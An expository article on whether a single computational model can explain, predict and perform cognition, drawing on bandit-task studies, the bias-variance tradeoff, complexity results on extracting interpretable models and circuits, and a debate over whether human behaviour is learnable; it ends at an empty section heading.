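# Explaining Cognition and Performing It: Whether One Model Can Do Both

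## What it means for a model to explain, predict or perform

A computational model of a mental ability is a set of equations or a computer program that takes in what a person has seen and done so far and produces behaviour, such as a choice, a chess move or the next word of a sentence. Psychologists have built such models since the 1950s to study learning, memory, language and decision-making. Engineers build programs for many of the same tasks, often with no interest in how people do them.

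Researchers judge models of cognition by three standards. A model explains how people do a task if it sets out the mechanism, the internal steps that produce the behaviour. Its predictive accuracy is how well it predicts what people will do, tested on data that weren't used to build it. Its task performance is how well it does the task, whether or not anybody does it that way. Researchers have long disputed whether one model can meet all three standards. One reason to think it can is that a model with the right mechanism should predict well, and a faithful copy of a skilled person should be skilled.

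To explain cognition, a model must contain the mechanism people use, and a person must be able to follow it. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of someone's brain might contain the right mechanism without helping readers understand it, and a two-line rule can be easy to follow but wrong about people. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its workings, whether or not they match how people think. An explanatory model is an interpretable one that also states a mechanism its makers believe people use. A model is opaque, or a black box, if its inputs and outputs are visible but nobody can readily follow its workings.

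### A task with two buttons

The two-armed bandit is simple enough to work through by hand. A person repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward with a probability that the person can learn only by trying it. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.) In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people choose between a left key and a right key for rewards of M&Ms and barbecue-flavoured crackers. In each 40-second block, one key gave a reward with a probability of 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08 and the other with a probability of 0.05. The better key varied between blocks. Thirty-four participants were healthy, 34 had unipolar depression and 33 had bipolar disorder.

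The usual cognitive model of this task, a small hand-built model whose parameters stand for psychological quantities, has two parts. One is a learning rule, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner:

V ← V + a(r − V)

V is the value a person currently attaches to an option, r is the reward just received, and a, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the surprise, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and the rule moves V part of the way toward r. If a = 0.3 and the left button has V = 0.5, a reward of 1 moves V to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the next press of the same button gives no reward, V drops to 0.455.

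The other part, the softmax rule, turns values into choices:

P(left) = exp(βV(left)) / [exp(βV(left)) + exp(βV(right))]

The sensitivity β sets how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the person presses at random, and when β is large they press the higher-valued button almost every time. If β = 3, the left button is worth 0.65 and the right button is worth 0.5, the probability of pressing left is about 0.61.

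Researchers fit the model by searching for the a and β that make a participant's actual choices most probable. Wilson and Collins (2019) write in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that the purpose is to probe the algorithms underlying behaviour. A fitted learning rate is therefore meant to describe the participant.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the person presses left. The model gave that press a probability of 0.61, so its negative log-likelihood for the trial is −ln 0.61, about 0.49. Had the person pressed right, the score would have been −ln 0.39, about 0.94. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over all the choices. A model that always gives each button a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 on every trial. Confident errors raise the score sharply, so a model that gives a probability of 0.99 to the button the person doesn't press scores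 4.6 for that trial.

A flexible enough model can score very well on choices it has already seen by memorising their quirks, so researchers hold some data back and score the model only on that. Dezfouli and colleagues did this for each participant in turn, training the model on the rest of the group and then predicting the missing person's choices. *Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023) used a larger public dataset on a four-armed bandit, training on 825 people and testing on 60 others. Both tests use new people but the same task, so a good score does not show that the model would work on a different task.

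People's responses are partly random, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. This limit is called the noise ceiling. In the running example, suppose the person really does press left with a probability of 0.61, so the cognitive model's probability is exactly right. The model will still be wrong on 39% of such trials, and its average score will be 0.61 × 0.49 + 0.39 × 0.94, or about 0.67. That is only slightly better than the coin-flipper's 0.69, but no model can get a better average score.

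Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a modeller can't tell from a mediocre score alone whether to keep improving a model. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the behaviour a model leaves unpredicted may be human randomness, in which case the modeller should stop, or a sign of a missing mechanism, in which case the modeller should carry on. Eckstein and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask how to decide whether the best model in a comparison fits "well enough".

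### Three models of the same choices

Two other models can be compared with the cognitive model. One is a recurrent neural network, which has many adjustable weights and carries a memory from trial to trial. Researchers train it to predict people's next choices without assuming anything about how people learn. The other is an agent designed or trained to collect as much reward as possible, without any human data.

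A person can follow the cognitive model, but it failed to reproduce a basic pattern in Dezfouli and colleagues' data. Healthy and depressed participants were *less* likely to repeat a press just after it earned a reward than after it did not. The model predicts the opposite. Starting from two buttons worth 0.5 each, with a = 0.3 and β = 3, it repeats a press with a probability of 0.61 after a reward and 0.39 after none. Other settings change the size of the gap but never its direction, because a reward always raises the value of the option that produced it. Dezfouli and colleagues call the model Q-learning, which is the same rule in a task this simple. They then built a more flexible version in which a higher value could make an option either more or less likely to be chosen. That version reproduced the drop in repetition, as did a plain logistic regression on past choices and rewards.

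The recurrent network still beat both of them on held-out participants in all three groups, so a model could match the obvious summary statistics and still miss regularities in the choices. Eckstein and colleagues found something similar with the four-armed bandit. The classic model learned to do the task but missed typical human patterns, such as how many times in a row people stick with one option, while their most flexible network reproduced every pattern they checked. In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022) also found their network more accurate than a model that sought reward and another that ignored it. All these researchers accept the same drawback, which is that the network's mechanism is spread over its weights and a psychologist cannot learn what people are doing by reading them.

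The predicting network is also poor at the bandit task. When Dezfouli and colleagues let their networks play alone, the networks favoured the better key, but less than the people had. The estimated gap between the probabilities of pressing the better and the worse key was 0.27 for healthy participants and 0.19 for the network trained on them. For the depressed group and its network, the gaps were 0.15 and 0.06. Some of this weakness is appropriate in a model of people, since a model of depressed patients that played better than they did would describe them inaccurately.

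The cognitive model also earns less reward than it could. Suppose it has learned the true payoffs in one of the easier blocks, 0.25 and 0.05. With β = 3, it presses the better key only 65% of the time and collects about 0.18 rewards per press, whereas always pressing the better key would collect 0.25. Raising β to 50 closes this gap almost completely, but the model then no longer describes anyone who plays the way those participants did.

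The agent that maximises reward is at the far end. Once it has worked out which key is better, it should press that key every time. This policy fails as a forecast of what people do because it gives the other key a probability of zero, so the negative log-likelihood becomes infinite the first time a person presses that key.

A real agent has to learn the payoffs as it goes, which allows more comparison with people. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks only to earn reward on a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs. They then compared 30 copies of the best design with 31 men on the same 300-trial problem. They measured task performance by cumulative regret, the total a player loses by not taking the best option, and found it was about the same for networks and people.

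People and the networks reached that result in different ways. The median person switched options on 31.5% of trials, and the median network on 14.5%. People sought out options whose payoffs they were unsure of, while the networks, if anything, avoided them.

People also tend to repeat earlier choices whatever the reward, a habit called perseveration. Neither the learning rule nor the softmax rule includes this habit, so modellers add a bonus to the value of the option chosen last. In the two-button example, a bonus of 0.1 raises the probability of pressing left again from 0.61 to 0.68. Perhaps surprisingly, networks trained only on reward perseverated more than people did. On a payoff scale centred on 50, the fitted bonus was about 10 points for people and about 17 for the networks. The networks and people therefore used different strategies even though they scored equally on the task.

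These examples involve two conflicts that writers often confuse. Interpretability conflicts with accuracy when a model people can understand predicts human behavior less well than one nobody can. Human-likeness conflicts with skill when a change that earns more reward, such as raising β, makes the model less like a person. Either conflict can occur without the other. The predicting network makes quite human choices even though it is opaque. "Always press the button that has paid off more often" is a rule anyone can follow, but it describes people badly.

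### Same predictions, different mechanisms

Even perfect prediction would not reveal the mechanism. Suppose one player keeps a single number in mind for the left button and uses the learning rule to update it after every press. Another player remembers every payoff the left button has ever given, a list that may run to hundreds, and takes a weighted average when choosing. The latest payoff gets a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147, with the weights continuing to shrink and the remainder going to the starting value. The two players always arrive at the same V, because the weighted average is just the learning rule multiplied out. They will therefore press each button with the same probabilities on any sequence of rewards, and no amount of choice data from this task can tell them apart. A researcher would need some other kind of evidence, perhaps whether a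 second memory task interferes with one player's choices.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information, and his terms are now standard. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. Here the problem is earning reward when payoffs are uncertain. The algorithmic level concerns what the system stores and what steps it takes, and this is where the two players differ. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as neurons or transistors. Most of the argument about explanation in cognitive science concerns the algorithmic level. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, defended working at that level before knowing how neurons carry out the steps. He noted that Mendel's genetics treated genes as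 abstract units for fifty years before anyone located them in chromosomes.

### Where the dispute began

Simon had worked on this with the computer scientist Allen Newell since the 1950s, and at first they wanted one program to explain, predict and perform. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory of problem solving should predict how a problem solver will perform and explain which processes the solver uses and what mechanisms carry them out. Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. They said they had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data, though they firmly believed that no practicable program could prove theorems without many of the processes people use.

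Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and it proved 38. They took this success as the most important evidence that the program resembled a human solver. They knew the objection that similar function does not imply similar process, but replied that a fully specified mechanism, sufficient to produce the behaviour, is strong evidence for a theory when no rival theory has one. The only other method anyone had specified was exhaustive search, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

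They also had behavioural evidence that the program, like people, did better when it had intermediate results to work from. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. Without them it failed, but when just one was restored as a kind of hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

A model's success at a task is stronger evidence that it works as people do when few rival models can match it. In 1958 there were few rivals. Today many methods do well on a bandit task, and the networks that matched people's regret while exploring differently show that similar performance does not imply a similar process. The hint experiment has held up better because it concerns where the program struggles.

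The general reason comes from Simon, who observed in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969) that one can often predict what a well-adapted system will do from its goals and surroundings, while assuming very little about its inner workings. An economist can say how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a sales tax without knowing how the firm makes decisions. Very different inner workings can therefore produce the same behaviour, as in the flight of birds and aeroplanes, and they become visible only when the system reaches its limits. A bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface, and an observer learns what its materials are like when somebody overloads it. By this reasoning, a psychologist learns more from people's failings on the bandit, the pointless repetitions and the switches away from a button that has just paid off, than from their successes.

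*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) credits Simon with the phrase "explanation from the outside" for an account that predicts or describes behaviour from an agent's environment and goal, without reference to cognition. The paper uses the phrase in criticising Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in 160 experiments.

Simon did not think psychologists could predict people's behaviour by studying only their environment. He wrote in the 1992 article that this would be possible if the mind were perfectly adaptable, just as one can predict the shape of a gelatin dessert from its mould. But different people use different strategies to solve even a simple puzzle, and those strategies cannot all be the best one. To predict what a person will do, a theorist has to know what that person knows and can hold in memory. Simon also favoured theories that "actually perform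 the tasks whose performance they explain", because he considered this a rigorous test of whether the proposed steps were sufficient.

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a 1973 commentary on the papers at a symposium, Newell praised the individual experiments as some of the best in the field but confessed to being distressed. He worried that psychology was accumulating isolated findings, each with its own small model, that did not combine into a larger theory. A separate model for each task is also easy to fit, since nothing learned from one task constrains the next. One remedy he proposed was a single system able to do everything the mind does, which Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) summarises as "one program for many tasks". He spent much of his later career, until his death in 1992, on a candidate called Soar. He presented it as a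 unified theory of cognition, in which one fixed set of mechanisms would have to do the tasks and account for how people do them. Simon respected the ambition but counted himself among those who aimed at "models of middle range", such as one program for how people learn lists of words and another for how they solve puzzles.

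## Why a false model can predict better than the true one

Newell and Simon expected one theory both to explain behaviour and to predict it. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that a model missing a real cause can forecast better than one with all the right causes. The model with the right causes would forecast best if researchers knew the true equation and the exact values of its parameters. Usually they know at best the equation's form and must estimate the parameters from a limited sample.

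### Three sources of error

Suppose a researcher fits a model to a sample and uses it to predict a new case. The expected prediction error is the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction, averaged over new cases and over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. It has three parts:

expected prediction error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise variance is the randomness that no model could predict, so it limits prediction in the same way as the noise ceiling. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many samples. Estimation variance is how much the prediction varies from one sample to the next.

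Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, explain bias and variance with a game of darts. Throws that cluster tightly to the left of the bull's-eye have high bias and low variance, while throws that scatter widely around it have low bias and high variance. They also imagine a model that ignores the data and gives every person the same extraversion score. Its estimation variance is zero, because no sample can change the prediction, but its bias is likely to be high.

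A researcher who wants to explain behaviour tries to keep bias low, because bias distorts the estimated effect of a cause. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and will accept some bias if it reduces the error from variance by more than the bias adds.

### Leaving out a real cause

Imagine that people's scores on a memory test depend on how long they studied (x1) and, slightly, on how well they slept (x2):

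y = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + noise

Both predictors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The noise has a variance of 1 and b2 is 0.1, so sleep has a real effect that is small compared with the noise.

A researcher who fits the true form has to estimate two coefficients from n people. Each estimate adds about 1/n to the expected error, bringing it to about 1 + 2/n. Dropping sleep makes the model false and adds b2², or 0.01, in squared bias. But it also removes the 1/n of error from estimating b2, so the expected error is about 1 + 0.01 + 1/n.

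| People in the sample | Expected error with both causes | Expected error without sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.040 | 1.030 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 1.015 |

The false model predicts better with fewer than about 100 people. The two models tie when b2 equals its standard error, which is the typical error in estimating it. If an effect is smaller than its standard error, the estimate is so unreliable that assuming the effect is zero gives better predictions.

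This example is a special case of a general condition that Shmueli gives for linear models. Omitting a cause is more likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the cause has a small effect or hardly varies, or the predictors are highly correlated. If sleep and study time had a correlation of 0.9, study time would account for most of the effect of sleep, and the crossing point would rise from 100 people to about 530.

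Something similar happened in a contest Netflix announced in 2006, which offered $1 million for improving its predictions of film ratings by 10%. One of the leading teams tried adding information about each film, such as its actors and director, but concluded that this did not improve its best models, which relied on patterns in the ratings. Actors and directors surely affect whether people like a film, so an explanation of why people like certain films could hardly leave them out.

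### What more data changes

As the sample grows, the error from estimating coefficients shrinks toward zero, but the bias of a model that leaves something out does not. With large samples, flexible models therefore tend to predict better than simple but incomplete theories.

Yarkoni and Westfall illustrate this with simulated data in which the true relationship is a quadratic curve. They fit a straight line, which has two coefficients, and a tenth-order polynomial, which has eleven and can bend up to nine times. In a small sample, the polynomial fits the noise and makes enormous errors on new data. In a large sample, it predicts better than the line, which cannot bend however much data there is. As a rough guide, if the line's squared bias were 0.1 and the noise variance 1, the polynomial's nine extra coefficients would add about 9/n to its expected squared error, so it would start to predict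 better than the line at around 90 observations.

Psychologists often worked with samples of a few dozen people, which gave simple models an advantage that had little to do with how the mind works. Since the 1970s, researchers have known that a formula giving every predictor the same weight often predicts better than a regression that estimates the weights from data. Yarkoni and Westfall explain this by the tradeoff between bias and variance. Equal weights are nearly always wrong, but they don't change with the sample. Some of the success of simple models in psychology is therefore weak evidence that people use simple mechanisms. By contrast, the network that beat the classic learning model in Eckstein and colleagues' study was trained on data from hundreds of people.

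Small samples also made effects look larger than they were. In the mid-1990s, several studies reported single gene variants that accounted for 3% to 7% of the variation in traits such as novelty-seeking. Later studies, which routinely included more than 10,000 people, found extremely small effects or none. Yarkoni and Westfall attribute the inflated early estimates to the wide scatter of estimates in small samples and journals' preference for large effects.

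The true model, a quadratic curve, has only three coefficients to estimate, so it would predict better than the polynomial on average at any sample size. But its advantage, about 8/n, would be less than 0.001 with 10,000 observations. With enough data, the true model and a flexible model that includes it as a special case predict almost equally well, so their scores on held-out data are little help in deciding which to believe.

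### Good predictions from spurious dynamics

Neuroscientists face this problem when they fit a flexible model to neural recordings and then study the model to learn how the brain works. In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) tested this practice on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer.

Genkin and Engel's model describes the activity of neurons as a ball rolling over a landscape of hills and valleys while random noise jostles it. The ball's position sets how often the neurons fire, and a valley is a state in which activity tends to settle. The landscape can have any shape, so the model covers many hypotheses, but a person can still see what the fitted landscape implies. Genkin and Engel generated firing data from a known landscape, then had a program recover it by adjusting the shape in small steps to make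 the data more probable.

The program found roughly the right landscape early on. It then added hills and valleys that did not exist in the true landscape, and these barely affected predictions of held-out data. A long series of models therefore predicted about equally well while implying different dynamics. The model with the best held-out score matched the true landscape in some simulations but had spurious features in others, because noise in the held-out data can favour the wrong model.

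*Interpretable and Predictive Models Based on High-Dimensional Data in Ecology and Evolution* compared nine methods on simulated data and found a similar gap for statistical models with many variables. Predictions approached the true target with more observations, larger effects and fewer variables, but the study concludes that researchers will not be able to identify the right variables accurately under many realistic sampling schemes in those fields.

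Genkin and Engel's remedy relies on real features recurring in every sample while noise differs. They fit the model to separate samples and compare landscapes of equal complexity, where complexity means how much structure a landscape gives the activity. The landscapes agree up to a certain complexity and then diverge, so the researcher keeps the most complex model for which they still agree. This method recovered the known landscapes in the artificial data. In recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing, it found two valleys, which suggests that the neurons switch between two states rather than fluctuate around one.

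Agreement between samples is good evidence that a result is not noise, but it doesn't reveal an error that every sample shares. If the model leaves out something important about the neurons, each sample may produce the same wrong valley. In terms of the error equation, the method detects estimation variance but not bias. It also needs a suitable measure of a fitted model's complexity, which Genkin and Engel considered an unsolved problem for ordinary neural networks. Engel accepted in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) that the method might not work for every AI tool in neuroscience.

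One way to look for shared errors is to test the method on a real brain where an experiment has already established the answer. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) did this for a later version of the flexible model, using recordings from an experiment that manipulated neurons with light. The study then applied the model to two monkeys judging the main colour of a checkerboard. Although average firing differed greatly between neurons, models fitted to each neuron separately produced similar landscapes, with a slope toward the correct choice and a single barrier in front of the wrong one.

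### Putting prediction first

Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to put prediction ahead of explanation in many research programmes. They argue that nobody can know in advance whether a behaviour has an explanation simple enough for people to understand. A psychologist who looks only for simple explanations may end up with an elegant theory that predicts very little.

They also complain that psychologists rarely test their models on new data. A typical paper reports how well a model fits the data used to build it, which can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, a regression with 20 weak predictors and 50 people appears on average to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, but it accounts for only 2% in new people. Shmueli describes the same habit in research on information systems. In a search of 1,072 papers from two leading journals, Shmueli and Otto Koppius found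 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, of which only seven had done the modelling or testing properly.

Researchers can overfit through their choice of analysis, even when the final model has only two predictors. A psychologist who tries several analyses and keeps the one with the most welcome result has fitted the noise. *Putting Psychology to the Test*, which also calls for more prediction, points out that psychologists get little corrective feedback. An engineer's bad calculation can bring down a bridge, but a psychologist can misunderstand p values for years without anything going visibly wrong.

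Yarkoni and Westfall recommend large samples, cross-validation and regularisation. In cross-validation, researchers hold back each part of the data in turn, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with each participant. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, which pulls the estimates toward zero. It adds bias in order to reduce variance.

Regularisation can improve on both models in the memory-test example. Leaving sleep out is equivalent to multiplying its estimated coefficient by 0, and including it at full strength is equivalent to multiplying by 1. With 50 people, the best multiplier is one third, which gives an expected error of about 1.027, compared with 1.030 without sleep and 1.040 with both causes at full strength. A researcher would need to know b2 to choose exactly one third, and choosing the multiplier by cross-validation loses some of the improvement. Still, the best forecast here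 comes from a model that includes both real causes and understates the effect of sleep. The best prediction in this example therefore requires a biased estimate, but it does not require leaving out a real cause.

Shmueli's argument therefore proves that the best model for explaining can differ from the best model for predicting, but not that it always does. With 200 people in the sample, the model that includes sleep is better for both. The argument also isn't a general case for opaque models, because the false model that predicts better with 50 people is simpler than the true one and just as easy to follow.

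Yarkoni and Westfall still want psychologists to seek explanations, and they still regard well-designed randomised experiments as the best evidence about causes. They expect attention to prediction to produce better explanations in the long run. One study they describe used brain scans to predict people's responses to faces they might have seen an hour earlier. The predictions were up to 90% accurate about whether people *thought* they recognised a face, but not consistently better than chance about whether they had actually seen it. This result matters for theories of memory and for whether courts should accept such scans, even though the predictive model isn't a theory of how people recognise faces. The study had only 20 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a memory trace.

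### Predicting what happens after a change

More data can improve a prediction without explaining the pattern behind it. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. A forecaster can use time spent to predict grades, and data on a million more students would make the forecast more precise. But working less would not help struggling students, because the pattern probably arises from able students finishing sooner. To identify that cause, a researcher needs background knowledge or a different kind of data, such as an experiment that changes how long students work.

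*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to classify research. It separates studies that focus on particular causes from those that focus on outcomes, and studies of situations as they are from studies of what happens when somebody changes them.

| | Situation stays much the same | Situation changes |
|---|---|---|
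| Focus on particular features or causes | Descriptive: describe the past or present | Explanatory: estimate the effect of a change |
| Focus on outcomes | Predictive: forecast similar cases | Integrative: predict outcomes in new situations from their causes |

Hofman, Sharma and Watts had already argued in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017) that predictive accuracy and interpretability are "complements, not substitutes" in evaluating an explanation. Integrative modelling applies this idea by requiring a model to predict unseen outcomes, as in machine learning, but under conditions that differ from those in the data used to fit it. A model that relies on an accidental association, such as the one between short study times and high grades, is likely to fail when the conditions change.

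Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that such work is rare. They suggest that researchers test models across domains or alternate between explanatory and predictive modelling, and that they state which of the four kinds each study belongs to. They also want researchers in each tradition to adopt the other's safeguards. Those who build predictive models would register their analyses in advance, and those who build explanatory ones would compete on shared tasks, as is common in machine learning.

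The bandit studies by Dezfouli and colleagues and by Eckstein and colleagues belong in the predictive cell because the task stayed the same. An integrative version might fit each model to choices made under one set of payoffs, then test it after the experimenter swaps the payoffs or stops rewarding one key. If the network still predicted choices better than the cognitive model, its advantage would be harder to dismiss as a collection of habits specific to the original task.

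## Why it can be hard to extract an interpretable model from an accurate one

A network that predicts people's choices better than any existing theory has presumably learned something the theories lack. A psychologist might therefore train the network first and then translate what it has learned into a model that people can follow. Researchers have done this in some cases, but Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) argue in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that in others the translation would take too much computing time, even if training the network is quick. Collecting more data would not remove this obstacle, because the data may already contain enough information to identify the interpretable model and finding it would still take too long.

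### Learning a model of a chosen form

The argument relies on a distinction from the mathematical theory of learning. Suppose a person's choices follow some rule from a known family, and a learning program is given a random sample of the choices but not the rule. In the standard framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the program succeeds if it very probably returns a model that makes few errors on new choices of the same kind. The program must also run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. An exponential running time such as 2^d grows much faster, doubling each time d increases by one.

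A proper learner must return a rule from the family, while an improper learner may return any model that predicts well and runs quickly, such as a large neural network. Reichman and colleagues connect proper learning with explanation because psychologists often explain choices by fitting a rule of a particular form, such as one that values a gamble by weighting each prize by its probability.

For some families, improper learning is feasible but proper learning is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as you can quickly check a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

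### Counting the attributes that matter

One of Reichman and colleagues' examples is a person deciding whether to buy a car. Each car has d yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is electric or white, and zi is 1 if the car has attribute i and 0 if it doesn't. The person counts how many of the attributes they care about are present and buys the car if the count reaches a threshold b:

buy if a1·z1 + a2·z2 + … + ad·zd ≥ b

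Each weight ai is 1 if the attribute matters to the person and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a buyer wants a car that is electric, cheap and roomy, will settle for any two of these, and doesn't care whether it is white. The weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 2. A psychologist who sees only the buyer's decisions has to work out which attributes count. With four attributes, there are only 16 subsets to try. With 30, there are about a billion, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 18 minutes. With 60, it would need more than 36,000 years. Better methods can skip many of the subsets, but nobody knows one that is efficient on every dataset. Valiant and Leonard Pitt proved in 1988 that learning rules of this form is NP-hard if the learner's answer must also have this form.

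The problem becomes easy if the weights can be any real numbers. Each decision gives a linear inequality, because the weighted sum must reach the threshold when the buyer purchases and fall short of it when the buyer refuses. The buyer's own 0-or-1 weights satisfy all of these inequalities, so a solution exists. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds a solution in polynomial time. With enough data, the weights it finds will also predict new decisions accurately.

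These weights may describe the buyer poorly. For example, linear programming might return weights of 1.0 for electric, 0.7 for cheap, 0.6 for roomy and −0.2 for white, with a threshold of 1.05. This model makes the same decision as the buyer on all 16 possible cars. But a psychologist reading the weights would conclude that the buyer cares most about a car being electric and slightly dislikes white ones, and both conclusions are false. A 0-or-1 rule is easier to interpret because it lists the attributes that matter and how many of them the buyer requires.

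In this example, the psychologist could recover the right attributes by rounding each weight to 0 or 1. But no quick conversion is likely to work on every problem. If one did, a researcher could use linear programming to find an accurate predictor, convert it into a 0-or-1 rule, and so solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

### Small models and guaranteed properties

A model can have an interpretable form and still be too large to follow. Reichman and colleagues mention decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions but become incomprehensible when they contain hundreds of questions. A psychologist might therefore look for a small model that fits the data as well as a large one. But deciding whether a neural network within a fixed size limit can fit a given dataset is NP-hard, so even when a large network fits the data, the psychologist may have no practical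 way to find a small one that does, or to learn whether one exists.

It can also be hard to establish that a network has a simple property that a theory requires. Most theories of choice imply that raising one prize in a gamble, say from $10 to $20, should not make the gamble less attractive if nothing else changes. A model with this property is called monotone. Testing a network on thousands of pairs of gambles might reveal a violation, but passing every test would not rule out violations among untested gambles. Reichman and colleagues note that certifying monotonicity is notoriously hard. For some kinds of network, it is intractable even to determine whether the output is ever nonzero.

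### Finding circuits inside a network

Other researchers look inside the network instead of fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. Many look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons that is enough to produce some behaviour. If a network of several thousand neurons does a task using only twenty of them, a person might be able to follow those twenty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, networks made of successive layers of simple units. These networks also form part of the transformers behind today's language models.

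In one version of the problem, a researcher has a network, one input and a size limit, and wants a circuit within that limit that still gives the whole network's output when everything else is deleted. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard. It remains hard even if the network has few layers, or if the researcher accepts a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. They report similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

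The shortcut of deleting neurons one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output can leave unnecessary neurons in the circuit, because neurons interact. If one neuron adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5, deleting either changes the total but deleting both does not. A search that tests single neurons will therefore keep both.

Adolfi and colleagues show that a less demanding search is feasible, for a circuit that gives the right output on a particular input and one neuron that the circuit needs to do so. A program can delete neurons until the output changes and then put the last one back. The remaining circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Some automated methods for finding circuits work in much this way, and Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why the circuits these methods return often contain unnecessary parts or fail on untested inputs.

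Neuroscientists who try to understand cognition through the brain's circuits face a related problem. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that this task would remain computationally hard, and hard to approximate, even if many of the practical obstacles disappeared.

### Whether human behaviour can be learned at all

The argument about proper learning assumes that an accurate predictor is easy to obtain. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) deny this for human behaviour in general in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can repeatedly draw error-free examples of situations and what people do in them. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, and has to produce a program, within some size limit, that does slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might.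 Even a modest probability of producing such a program counts as success. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and offer a proof that it is intractable.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In Hirahara's problem, one is given yes-or-no data and a guarantee that either a small program can predict every answer or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, a researcher could run it on these data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A program that beat chance would show that the answers were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they almost certainly were not. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

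They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to approximate human behaviour, and that psychologists who use these systems as models of cognition will distort their understanding of it. They extend this conclusion to substantial abilities such as language and reasoning. If they are right, there will be no accurate general model of human behaviour from which to extract an interpretable one.

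Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the proof. The contradiction arises only if Dr. Ingenia's method also works on the artificial data in Hirahara's problem, and a method that learns from human behaviour might not. The formal definition of AI-by-Learning requires little more than that a computer can generate samples of the data in polynomial time, so the proof never uses the fact that the data come from people. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels for photographs", the same reasoning would show that no program could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, though neural networks learned to do so years ago.

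Human behaviour has structure that a learning program can exploit. For example, a program that predicts chess players' moves can ignore illegal ones. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose outputs can't be learned from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper for such algorithms, and that recording the intermediate steps might make the learning problem easier. Leaving those steps out can also make the problem trivially impossible. For example, no program can learn to predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but this has little to do with whether programs can learn human cognition.

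Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The theorem establishes that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't establish whether human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is. The networks that predict choices on bandit tasks don't settle the question either, because a bandit task has a few fixed options, while van Rooij and colleagues are concerned with open-ended abilities.

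### Where extraction is still feasible

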